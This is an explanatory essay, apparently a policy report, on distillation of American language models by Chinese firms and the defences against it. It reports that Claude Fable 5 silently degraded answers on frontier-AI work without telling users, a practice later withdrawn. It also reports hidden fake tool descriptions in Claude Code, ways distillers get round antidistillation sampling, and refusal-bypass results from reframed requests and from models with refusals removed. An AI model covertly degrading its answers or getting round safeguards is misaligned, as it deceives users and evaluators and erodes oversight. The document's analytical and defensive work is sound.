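This control is weakest against campaigns that resemble normal use, such as Moonshot's alleged forwarding of its customers' questions. When a campaign uses several routes, each host also sees only its own part. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators combine their records. The three largest American developers already exchange information about distillation. They also need the aggregators' help to identify customers, but the aggregators earn money from the traffic.

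### Anthropic's October figures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives the first estimate of these controls' combined effect. It says early evidence suggests that they have reduced the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. In a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company puts the number of reasoning tokens extracted at "10 to 100 times lower" than before, which is the same range expressed as a multiple. The company also compares the system's robustness with that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons.

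Anthropic made these measurements on its own platform, and nobody outside the company has audited them. It can count only the extraction it detects, so the figures would look better if a distiller found a method it didn't notice. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attack on the new defences. Clubic adds that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

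The measure also concerns reasoning tokens, so a distiller who gave up on hidden traces and trained on summaries and final answers might hardly appear in it. Javaheri and colleagues' results suggest that such a distiller could do nearly as well. Part of the reduction may therefore come from distillers changing their method.

Even a real reduction of this size could leave a lot of data. If Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges had fallen by 90 to 99%, between 1.5 and 15 million would have remained, more than the roughly 800,000 examples used to train the models distilled from R1. Exchanges without reasoning are less useful, but a company that chooses its questions carefully could still make good use of what is left.

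These controls don't affect conversations bought from resellers or apps, and they don't protect other hosts. A distiller who finds Claude too expensive can move to a competitor, as Zhipu allegedly did, and Anthropic says the problem requires cooperation across the industry, The Tribune reports.

### Antidistillation sampling

A host could also let distillers have the text but make it bad training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known method, which changes how the teacher picks each token, favouring tokens that are still plausible but would worsen the performance of a student model trained on them.

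With antidistillation sampling, the probability of picking token $v$ becomes

$$P(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(v)\right)$$

where $p_T(v)$ is the teacher's own probability for the token, the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new part is $\hat{\Delta}(v)$, an estimate of how much a student would be harmed by learning to write $v$ at this point. The host sets $\lambda$ to decide how much that counts. At zero, the formula gives ordinary sampling.

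An example with invented numbers reuses the equation-solving teacher from earlier, with the temperature at 1.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | $\lambda\hat{\Delta}$ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.39 |
| expand | 0.30 | 0 | 0.32 |
| substitute | 0.09 | +1 | 0.26 |
| guess | 0.01 | +1 | 0.03 |

The words "substitute" and "guess" would harm the student model equally, but "guess" remains rare because the teacher model gives it a low probability. The teacher's probabilities therefore keep the text reasonably sensible.

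The difficult part is estimating the harm, since the host doesn't know what student the distiller has. Savani and colleagues use a small stand-in, called a proxy student. In principle, the host could train the proxy on each possible next token and see how much worse it became at, say, mathematics. With a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, that would be hopelessly slow, so they use a shortcut:

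$$\hat{\Delta}(v) = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(v) - \log p_{\theta}(v)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the proxy's weights, $g$ is the direction of weight change that worsens its mathematics fastest, and $\epsilon$ is a very small number. The host keeps a normal copy and a slightly damaged copy of the proxy, and compares the probabilities they give to each token. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the normal copy does, training on that token would push a student towards the same damage.

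A small training step on token $v$ changes the proxy's loss in proportion to the inner product of $g$ and the gradient of $\log p_\theta(v)$. This inner product is also the rate at which $\log p_\theta(v)$ changes when the weights move along $g$. The shortcut therefore lets the host compute $g$ once, in advance, and then run a small model only twice for each token it generates.

Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, so the method had to work on a student from another family. The teacher could still answer 70% of the questions correctly, but training on its traces made the student worse. Making the teacher's text more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

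Antidistillation sampling is a real advance on that, but it still makes the host's own model less accurate. Libon and colleagues summarise the trade-off as a loss of about 40% in the student's accuracy for a 20% drop in the teacher's. A company whose customers pay for its model's accuracy could hardly accept this for all of them. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% drop would be too much.

With some effort, a distiller can also recover some of the student's lost performance. Libon and colleagues repeated the original experiment and found that basic cleaning of the collected text recovered much of it, with no extra requests. After cleaning, the student always did better than an untrained one. With twice as many requests, the distiller recovered almost all of the lost performance at the three weakest settings. A host can't easily prevent this by limiting retries, because the method makes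 the teacher wrong more often, so honest customers have to retry too. The strongest settings failed when the distiller could influence how the teacher began its answer. Some hosts offer this feature, but Anthropic has removed it from its recent models.

Reinforcement learning after distillation further weakens the defence. Javaheri and colleagues tested the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two lower strengths, the student was worse after distillation but caught up almost completely after reinforcement learning. It also did better than a student that had skipped distillation, so the spoiled traces were still useful. At the highest strength, the harm lasted, but the teacher was so inaccurate that it had little left worth copying.

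Several later methods try to improve on this. DOGe fine-tunes the teacher to write text that is hard to learn from, PART rewrites traces after the teacher has produced them, and TraceGuard also considers whether a distiller could recognise the changes. According to Libon and colleagues, all three were tested only against a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. These results are weak evidence of how well the methods would work against a more determined distiller, such as a company with thousands of accounts and its own reinforcement learning.

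### Silent changes and Claude Fable 5

Altering answers would harm honest users less if the host did it only to people it suspected of distillation. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Anthropic had tried something similar three months earlier and given it up within days.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its announcement described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer any request these classifiers caught, and that users would be told. The 319-page system card described a further limit that the announcement left out. According to an excerpt published by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic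 had reduced Claude's effectiveness for requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as help with pretraining systems or AI chip design. Fable did not tell users when this happened.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a LessWrong post, describes the backlash outside Anthropic as seemingly unanimous. According to WinBuzzer (2026), researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations and advanced development work. For example, someone measuring how well Fable writes training code might have recorded a deliberately weakened answer as the model's true ability.

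By 11 June, Anthropic had told Wired that it would make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right," it said. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this kind of refusal altogether. The hidden limits covered more than distillation, although WinBuzzer calls them anti-distillation safeguards. Someone can build a competing model with Claude's help without training it on Claude's answers, and the announcement had already promised a visible response to suspected distillation.

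The agencies' proposal is narrower because it depends on how a customer behaves, not on what the customer is working on. The main objection is that hosts sometimes mistake other customers for distillers, and a silent mistake is much harder to correct. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" and the author was switched to the weaker model. Fable later answered the same question normally. If the switch had been silent, the author would have had no reason to complain, and Anthropic would have had one less report of a false alarm.

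Secrecy has a purpose, since a distiller who sees a block knows which requests to change. WinBuzzer notes that visible limits may be easier to probe. However, the agencies say that Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of what they collect and detecting countermeasures. A distiller who runs such checks is more likely to notice a subtly altered answer than an ordinary customer who trusts it.

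The research gives little reason to expect that altering outputs would do much to hinder distillation. If reinforcement learning removes the effects of small alterations and large ones are easy to spot, few alterations may work. Subtle errors might last longer in work that a program can't check, such as essays or the grades a teacher gives a student's answers. Nobody has published a test of this at the scale of the alleged campaigns, and a wrongly suspected customer would also find errors hardest to notice in this kind of work.

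Anthropic seems to have used a milder form of deception in Claude Code, its programming tool. Libon and colleagues cite its leaked source code, which included a feature that silently added descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist, but ideally the customer would still get the same answer.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

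A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the host builds into its model's text. It withholds nothing from the distiller, but it may later provide evidence of distillation. For example, the host could use a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves at each position and slightly favour one of them. An ordinary text of 1,000 tokens would contain about 500 from the favoured halves, and chance would rarely shift that count by more than about 30. A text with 600 would almost certainly carry the watermark.

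If a student trains on enough of this text, it may pick up the same preference. The host could then collect text from the suspect model and repeat the count. Finding the preference there would be much better evidence than a model calling itself Claude, because a model can imitate the name without picking up the secret statistical pattern. A host could also plant more specific patterns, called fingerprints, in its answers to suspicious accounts.

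If a watermark's preference is slight, it has very little effect on honest users but is also easy to lose. Javaheri and colleagues note that subtle patterns in generated text often break when someone rephrases it. Developers already rephrase text, as DeepSeek did with some of R1's reasoning, and a student trained on imitation traces is never trained on the teacher's original wording. Mixing the marked text with other data would weaken the pattern further.

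A positive result, like a resemblance in style, wouldn't show who had collected the text, because answers posted on the web and resold transcripts would carry the same watermark. To tie a model to a particular campaign, Anthropic would have to use a different watermark pattern for each group of suspicious accounts before banning those accounts.

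## Restrictions on Chinese-controlled customers

These output controls apply to customers a host has already accepted, but a host can also refuse to sell to a customer. American developers first excluded whole countries. OpenAI then added identity checks for organisations, and Anthropic began to consider who owns the customer.

### Country, identity and ownership

OpenAI has never officially offered its models in China. Until mid-2024, it blocked requests when it detected a virtual private network or a similar disguise, but otherwise enforced the restriction lightly, according to *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere*. In June 2024, it emailed developers in China that it would block their API requests from 9 July. It gave no specific reason, and GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that neither the American nor the Chinese government had forced it to act.

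Even honest customers can find a location rule hard to follow. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received the warning and tried to comply. He used several API keys for different projects and couldn't tell which was sending traffic from an unsupported region.

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document from a supported country before they could use some of its most advanced models. A user can fake a location with just a proxy server, but needs a real document or a good forgery to pass this check. However, the document identifies only the person who presents it, not their employer.

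Anthropic addressed that gap on 4 September 2025 in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*. The rule excludes any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region such as China, wherever it operates. This includes organisations "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by companies headquartered in those regions, so it covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

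Anthropic gave two main reasons for the restrictions. The first was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and a subsidiary abroad could use Claude to build products that end up serving the Chinese military. The second was that subsidiaries could use distillation to advance their own models and compete with American companies.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls Anthropic's restriction the first of its kind by an American AI company. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some of the customers Anthropic gave up had never distilled a model.

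### One customer in Singapore

OpenAI and Google did not follow Anthropic in restricting Chinese-controlled customers. In July 2026, both confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. The sales were legal, although the three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it links to China's military.

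OpenAI lets Chinese-owned companies use its products in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation, and argues that nationality alone shouldn't decide who gets access. Google serves customers in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) reports that Google admits a geographic limit is easy to get around and Anthropic admits its ownership ban is hard to enforce.

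Cloud providers can have their own policies. When OpenAI blocked China in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, on servers outside China. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's ownership rule also covers indirect customers.

Suppose a software company is registered in Singapore and all its staff work there. A company in Hangzhou owns 60% of it, and its Singaporean founders own the rest. OpenAI and Google may serve it because their rules are based on location, but Anthropic may not because its rule is based on ownership. The table lists cases that differ from this one in a few details.

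| Customer | Location rule | Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore company, 60% Hangzhou-owned | may serve | may not serve |
| The same company, but its staff forward the answers to Hangzhou | may not serve | may not serve |
| Singapore company, 45% Hangzhou-owned | may serve | may serve, unless the Hangzhou company controls it in some other way |
| Singapore company with Singaporean owners and a Chinese chief engineer | may serve | may serve |

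Ownership through several layers is harder to judge. If the Hangzhou company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the Singapore company, its economic share is only 36%, but it can outvote the other owners at both levels. Anthropic's announcement gives no method for calculating indirect ownership, though its broader wording about control would probably exclude this customer.

The Chinese government also considers more than where a company is registered. According to Fortune (2026), it asserted jurisdiction over Manus, an AI start-up registered in Singapore, because the company still had a presence in China.

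Anthropic clarified which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover, effective 12 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Since 20 November, OpenAI has required its prior approval for routers and gateways, which give other people direct access to its models. Apps that only use a model to power their own features don't need approval.

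Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy now forbids using its models to write training data, tasks or reinforcement learning environments for a competing model, to grade or rank that model's answers, or to filter its data. The ban also applies to anyone who commissions this work or does it for someone else.

### Did the rules change anyone's behaviour?

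The 2024 block affected ordinary developers. Chinese AI companies competed for the users OpenAI was dropping, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools* reports that they urged developers to switch to Chinese products. The block therefore helped create customers for the companies OpenAI would later accuse of distillation.

There is little sign that the rules reduced distillation. All the campaigns for which Anthropic has published dates took place in 2026, after its ownership rule took effect, and the rule plainly excluded Alibaba, the largest alleged distiller. Distillation might have been greater without the rule, but no host has published the before-and-after figures needed to tell.

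OpenAI sold API access to Alibaba-affiliated users until June 2026, when it suspended them because it suspected them of distillation. It says it told the US government. A host that restricts customers by location may therefore supply a distiller until it notices the distillation. But it also knows the customer's name, whereas Anthropic had to trace Alibaba through thousands of fraudulent accounts. OpenAI hasn't said how much data Alibaba collected, so it's unclear which company's policy let Alibaba collect more.

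Resellers weaken all three kinds of rule because the account holder appears to satisfy them. Uren, citing research by Zilan Qian, writes that intermediaries supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity papers. If those fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the checks in person. An ownership test doesn't help when the named customer is an individual with no visible connection to a Chinese company.

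Despite the ban, Chinese users can pay resellers 70 to 90% less than Anthropic's official prices for Claude. Resellers can offer these discounts because they collect free sign-up credits, split subscriptions and sell users' logs. Some secretly substitute a cheaper model, which would spoil a distiller's data, but a large company can test for this.

Most of the people these rules exclude aren't distillers. Uren's list of grey-market customers includes professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, the top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions, according to a House committee report described in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. If the aim is to stop distillation, excluding a student in Shanghai is a mistake, and it also sends the student to a reseller, whose logs a distiller can buy.

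One of Anthropic's two stated aims for its ownership rule is to keep Claude away from companies that Chinese intelligence services can compel to cooperate. Under that aim, excluding a Chinese-owned software company in Singapore is deliberate, even if the company has done nothing wrong. Because Anthropic gave two aims, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about which companies are wrongly excluded.

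### What a host could claim in court

Terms of use are a contract, so a host can close the account of a customer who breaks them and sue for damages. But a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. A distiller who buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the host's terms, and the reseller may have used a false name. Even if a host won in an American court, it might have trouble collecting from a company with few assets outside China. Anthropic announced no lawsuits when it accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

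Copyright would be more powerful because it binds people who never signed anything. But American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), and a language model's answer may not have one. Even if an answer qualified, OpenAI might not own the copyright, because its terms give the customer whatever rights exist in the answer. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls questions about who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

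A trade-secret claim requires information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Answers that a host sends to millions of people hardly qualify. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, particularly if the host encrypts it. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act treats misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, as an improper way to get a secret. A distiller would therefore argue that studying a model's answers is reverse engineering, and the host would argue that using fake accounts is misrepresentation.

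The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer access, forbids people from accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access they have. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people don't exceed their access merely by using information for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a model on Claude's answers has therefore probably not broken this law. A host would have a stronger case against someone who used stolen API keys or kept opening accounts after a ban.

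The White House considers the last two laws inadequate against large-scale distillation, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese article on the proposed American legislation.

### The charge of hypocrisy

American developers trained their models on other people's writing, usually without asking. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. It has also faced a lawsuit over collecting content from Reddit. Many people online found it ironic when Anthropic complained about DeepSeek five months after the settlement.

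The developers answer that American copyright law permits training as fair use. Before the settlement, the judge in the authors' case had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't. By that reasoning, learning from someone else's text can be acceptable even if the way a company obtained it is not. Anthropic could apply the same distinction to distillers, whom it accuses of using false identities, but the distinction also counts against Anthropic for keeping pirated books.

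The charge weakens Anthropic's claim to have suffered a special kind of theft. But whether distillation spreads dangerous capabilities, and how serious that would be, doesn't depend on how American companies got their training data.

American developers also restrict each other. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing products. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not cut off Anthropic's access. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access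 for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but did not say whether OpenAI would qualify.

Two months earlier, Anthropic had cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

These cases show that Anthropic also enforces its terms against companies that aren't Chinese. They also show that much of the motive is commercial, since nobody suggested that OpenAI would release a Claude-trained model without safeguards. Chinese models influence Western ones too, as with Thinking Machines' reported use of Kimi K2.5.

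### Washington's measures

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made distillation a matter of national policy in a memo on 23 April 2026. He wrote that foreign companies were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract American models' capabilities, and that distillation let them strip out safety measures. He promised that the government would share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work with them on best practices and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Uren was unimpressed that the government had committed only to exploring penalties.

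Congress has considered harsher measures. A report by the House China committee recommended that the Justice Department consider prosecutions and that the Commerce Department evaluate DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for its Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. American suppliers need a licence to export controlled goods to companies on that list.

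The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, by Bill Huizenga, a Republican. It would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models, and consider adding them to the Entity List and imposing emergency economic sanctions on them. Critics cited by 何 object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect decide which conduct exposes a competitor to federal sanctions. The critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each company the government names, and protection for open-source development and safety research.

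A requirement to publish evidence would address the main weakness in the agencies' September advisory. It could also expose how hosts detect distillers.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | identify distillers and consider sanctions | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection; not law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | have the standards agency NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards | introduced on 22 October; with a House committee |
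| China AI Power Report Act | require yearly reports on Chinese AI, including illicit acquisition of intellectual property | a House committee approved its version 47–0 in January; senators introduced theirs in August |
| ADVERSARIES Act | review whether American affiliates of blacklisted companies can get what their parents can't | senators introduced it in August |

MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* notes that the second bill would shut out companies whose parent companies are headquartered in China, a test similar to Anthropic's. The last two bills, described in The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, are mainly about gathering information.

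In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass Huizenga's bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the measures competing for a place in the year-end defence bill concerned chip exports. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 expires and must be reintroduced in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

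The government has imposed no sanctions specifically for distillation. Reuters reported in June that the Commerce Department planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the administration had still taken no such action by mid-October. In November, the department listed Megaspeed, a data-centre company accused of helping to supply China with restricted chips, and six other Southeast Asian companies.

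In June 2026, the government tried a much stricter restriction. It barred non-Americans from using Anthropic's Mythos model, and its export controls also covered Fable. Uren thinks these controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. The government lifted them by the end of the month.

Its most substantial action restricts computing power. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement depends on ownership, as Anthropic's rule does, and covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Our Singapore company would therefore count as Chinese.

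The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers also need a licence if the rented computing power is used to train or supply models for such customers. On a broad reading, this could affect an American host that serves Chinese-owned companies from a large data centre abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Commerce Department has the legal authority to impose all of these requirements. The department had previously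 said that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and it had supported a bill that would give it the authority, but Congress hasn't passed the bill.

People familiar with the Chinese companies expect the chip rule to slow them down. Zhipu may delay GLM-5.5 from late 2026 to early 2027 or later, and Moonshot expects the time between its large models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing, according to a Reuters report summarised in Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ* (2026). These predictions come from companies with an interest in looser rules, but nobody has reported a comparable delay from losing access to Claude.

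### Beijing's response

China publicly objected to the threat of sanctions in late July, as China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in September and proposed export controls of its own on 16 October. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026) reports that it would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26, and that the government could approve it by the end of 2026.

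The draft applies to the most advanced models. It sets thresholds of 10²⁶ operations of training computation and two trillion parameters, and considers whether a model ranks among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs. The ministry describes the controls as targeted and limited.

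Future open-weight releases are less certain. If exceeding one threshold is enough to trigger the rules, and the final version treats publication as an export, Moonshot would need permission to publish another model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion, is far below the size limit, though a high enough ranking could bring it under the rules. A Chinese developer without permission to publish its model could sell foreigners only hosted access to it.

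## Whether refusals on hosted models still matter

Nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded, whatever Beijing decides about future releases. Some Americans conclude that hosts should refuse fewer requests. *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), a letter by Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who campaigns for open models, quotes former White House adviser David Sacks as saying there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue".

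Applied to distillation, the substitution argument becomes a case for futility with four premises:

1. Open-weight models inherit capability from hosted ones.
2. What they inherit includes hazardous capability.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.
4. People who want to misuse AI will switch to these models.

If all four are true, refusing a dangerous request achieves very little.

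### Testing the premises

Chinese developers have probably gained something from American models' outputs, though nobody knows how much. The argument that refusals on hosted models are futile barely depends on this, because someone planning an attack can use GLM-5.3 whether its hacking ability came from an American model or from Zhipu's own reinforcement learning.

Hazardous capability matters most, wherever it came from, because removing a model's refusals does little for a misuser if the model can't do the dangerous task. Whether open models have that capability depends on the task and the date. In July 2026, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the most capable comparison models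 did so on 20 of the tasks on average. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the difference roughly measures what those safeguards were blocking at the time. A month later, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test on the same engine. Open models therefore lacked this skill in July but were much closer to having it by the end of August.

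The evidence on other weapons is thinner. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism. Of the 27 models tested, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Only four of the 27 were closed, so at least 11 of the 15 had open weights. However, one such answer is far from enough for a workable attack. Similarly, CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 has weaker biology safeguards shows that the model answers more readily, but doesn't measure how much its answers would help.

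The premise about removing refusals has the strongest support. In Hadley's pilot, two models with their safety training deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Removing refusals can make a model worse at other things, and Hadley notes that nobody has publicly shown how it affects the newest and largest models. For hacking, there may be few refusals to remove, since GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests.

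The premise that researchers have tested least is that misusers will switch to an open-weight model stripped of its refusals. Hadley argues that terrorists have good reason to switch. They tend to choose technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and a stripped model on private hardware also needs no account and leaves no log with a provider. But a model as large as K3 won't run on a home computer, so a misuser would have to rent a lot of hardware or find someone who offers a stripped copy as a service. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier, not a safety property, because a single willing host would remove it for everyone.

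His organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. They show that violent people use AI, but not that refusals drove them from hosted models to open ones.

Some people who want to misuse a model may not need to switch to an open-weight one, because hosted models don't always refuse. Across all the models in the pilot, about a third of the answers gave usable help, and changing only the stated reason for a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Claude was among the safest models tested, but Hadley concludes that whether a model is open or closed isn't what separates the safer models from the less safe ones.

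### The opposite inference

The same facts can support tighter control of hosted models. If their outputs are used to train open models, controlling those outputs protects the public in two ways. It denies help to people who would misuse the hosted model, and it delays the open model they would use instead. The computer scientist Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, writes that if the distillation claims hold, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". If so, the companies paying those bills have some power to slow the supply of open substitutes.

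Unlike the case for futility, this inference does depend on inheritance. The three kinds of safeguard also differ in how well they cover the two paths:

| Safeguard | Direct misuse of the hosted model | Inheritance by open models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | strongest here, because they withhold the dangerous answer itself | weak, because harmless answers still get through |
| Output controls | weak, because a user who can't see the reasoning still gets the answer | stronger, but distillers can still use summaries, final answers and resold conversations |
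| Customer restrictions | partial, because they exclude some people but resellers get round them | weak so far, since large campaigns continued under Anthropic's ownership rule |

Refusals do little about inheritance because they leave harmless answers available for training. Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much this matters in hazardous chemistry. They express the result as the share of a gap that training closes:

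$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{F - W}{S - W}$$

where $W$ is the open model's score before training, $F$ is its score afterwards, and $S$ is the score of a hosted model with its safeguards defeated. Harmless answers from a safeguarded Claude model recovered about 40% of the gap. With invented scores, an open model that started at 1, against 6 for the unrestricted hosted model, would reach 3.

The requests gave the hosted model no reason to refuse, so better refusals of dangerous requests wouldn't have prevented this. Refusals still limited the damage, because training on harmful answers worked better than training on harmless ones. Another AI model graded the written answers and nobody carried them out, but the grader's preferences matched those of human experts 88% of the time in a small check. The models were old by 2026 standards. The paper found that stronger teachers passed on more,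 so a current teacher might do more damage.

A host could refuse all requests about advanced chemistry, but it would lose chemists with legitimate uses for the model. Output controls are better suited to limiting distillation because they don't require the host to recognise a dangerous subject. Anthropic's claimed reduction of 90 to 99% applies to reasoning taken from requests of every kind.

Very strict customer restrictions might cover both paths. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. For models on general sale, Uren expects the grey market to adapt to anything short of an outright ban. Just Security calls companies' own defences "triage", because a distiller who gets caught faces almost no consequences. Both assessments predate Anthropic's autumn measures, which may prove them too pessimistic.

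### What a delay is worth

A worked example shows how refusals and output controls depend on each other. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a hosted model gains a hazardous capability, ten people a month ask it for dangerous help, and refusals stop eight of them. Open models match the capability after 4 months if the distillation channel is open and after 9 if it is closed. To be fair to the case for futility, suppose also that removing an open model's refusals costs nothing and that everyone switches as soon as the open model is good enough. The number of people whom refusals leave without an equally capable model is then

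$$G = r\,n\,L$$

where $n$ is the number of people who ask each month, $r$ is the share refused and $L$ is the lag in months. The last column of the table relaxes one assumption. It counts the requests stopped over a full year if a quarter of the people refused never switch, because they lack the hardware, the skill or the patience.

| Situation | Lag | Stopped if everyone switches | Stopped in a year if a quarter never switch |
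|---|---|---|---|
| Channel open | 4 months | 32 | 48 |
| Channel closed, open models depend heavily on hosted outputs | 9 months | 72 | 78 |
| Channel closed, open models would have got there alone in 5 months | 5 months | 40 | 54 |

If everyone switches to open models once they catch up, refusals stop 32 requests when distillation is possible and 72 when it is blocked, so blocking it adds 40. If open models would have needed only 5 months to catch up without distillation, blocking it adds only 8. Refusals stop the first 32 in both cases. The dispute over how much distillation contributes therefore matters mostly for the value of output controls, and much less for the value of refusals.

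Closing the channel would not stop any of these misusers if the hosted model refused nothing. The hosted model would help all ten people a month from the first day, so none of them would need an open model.

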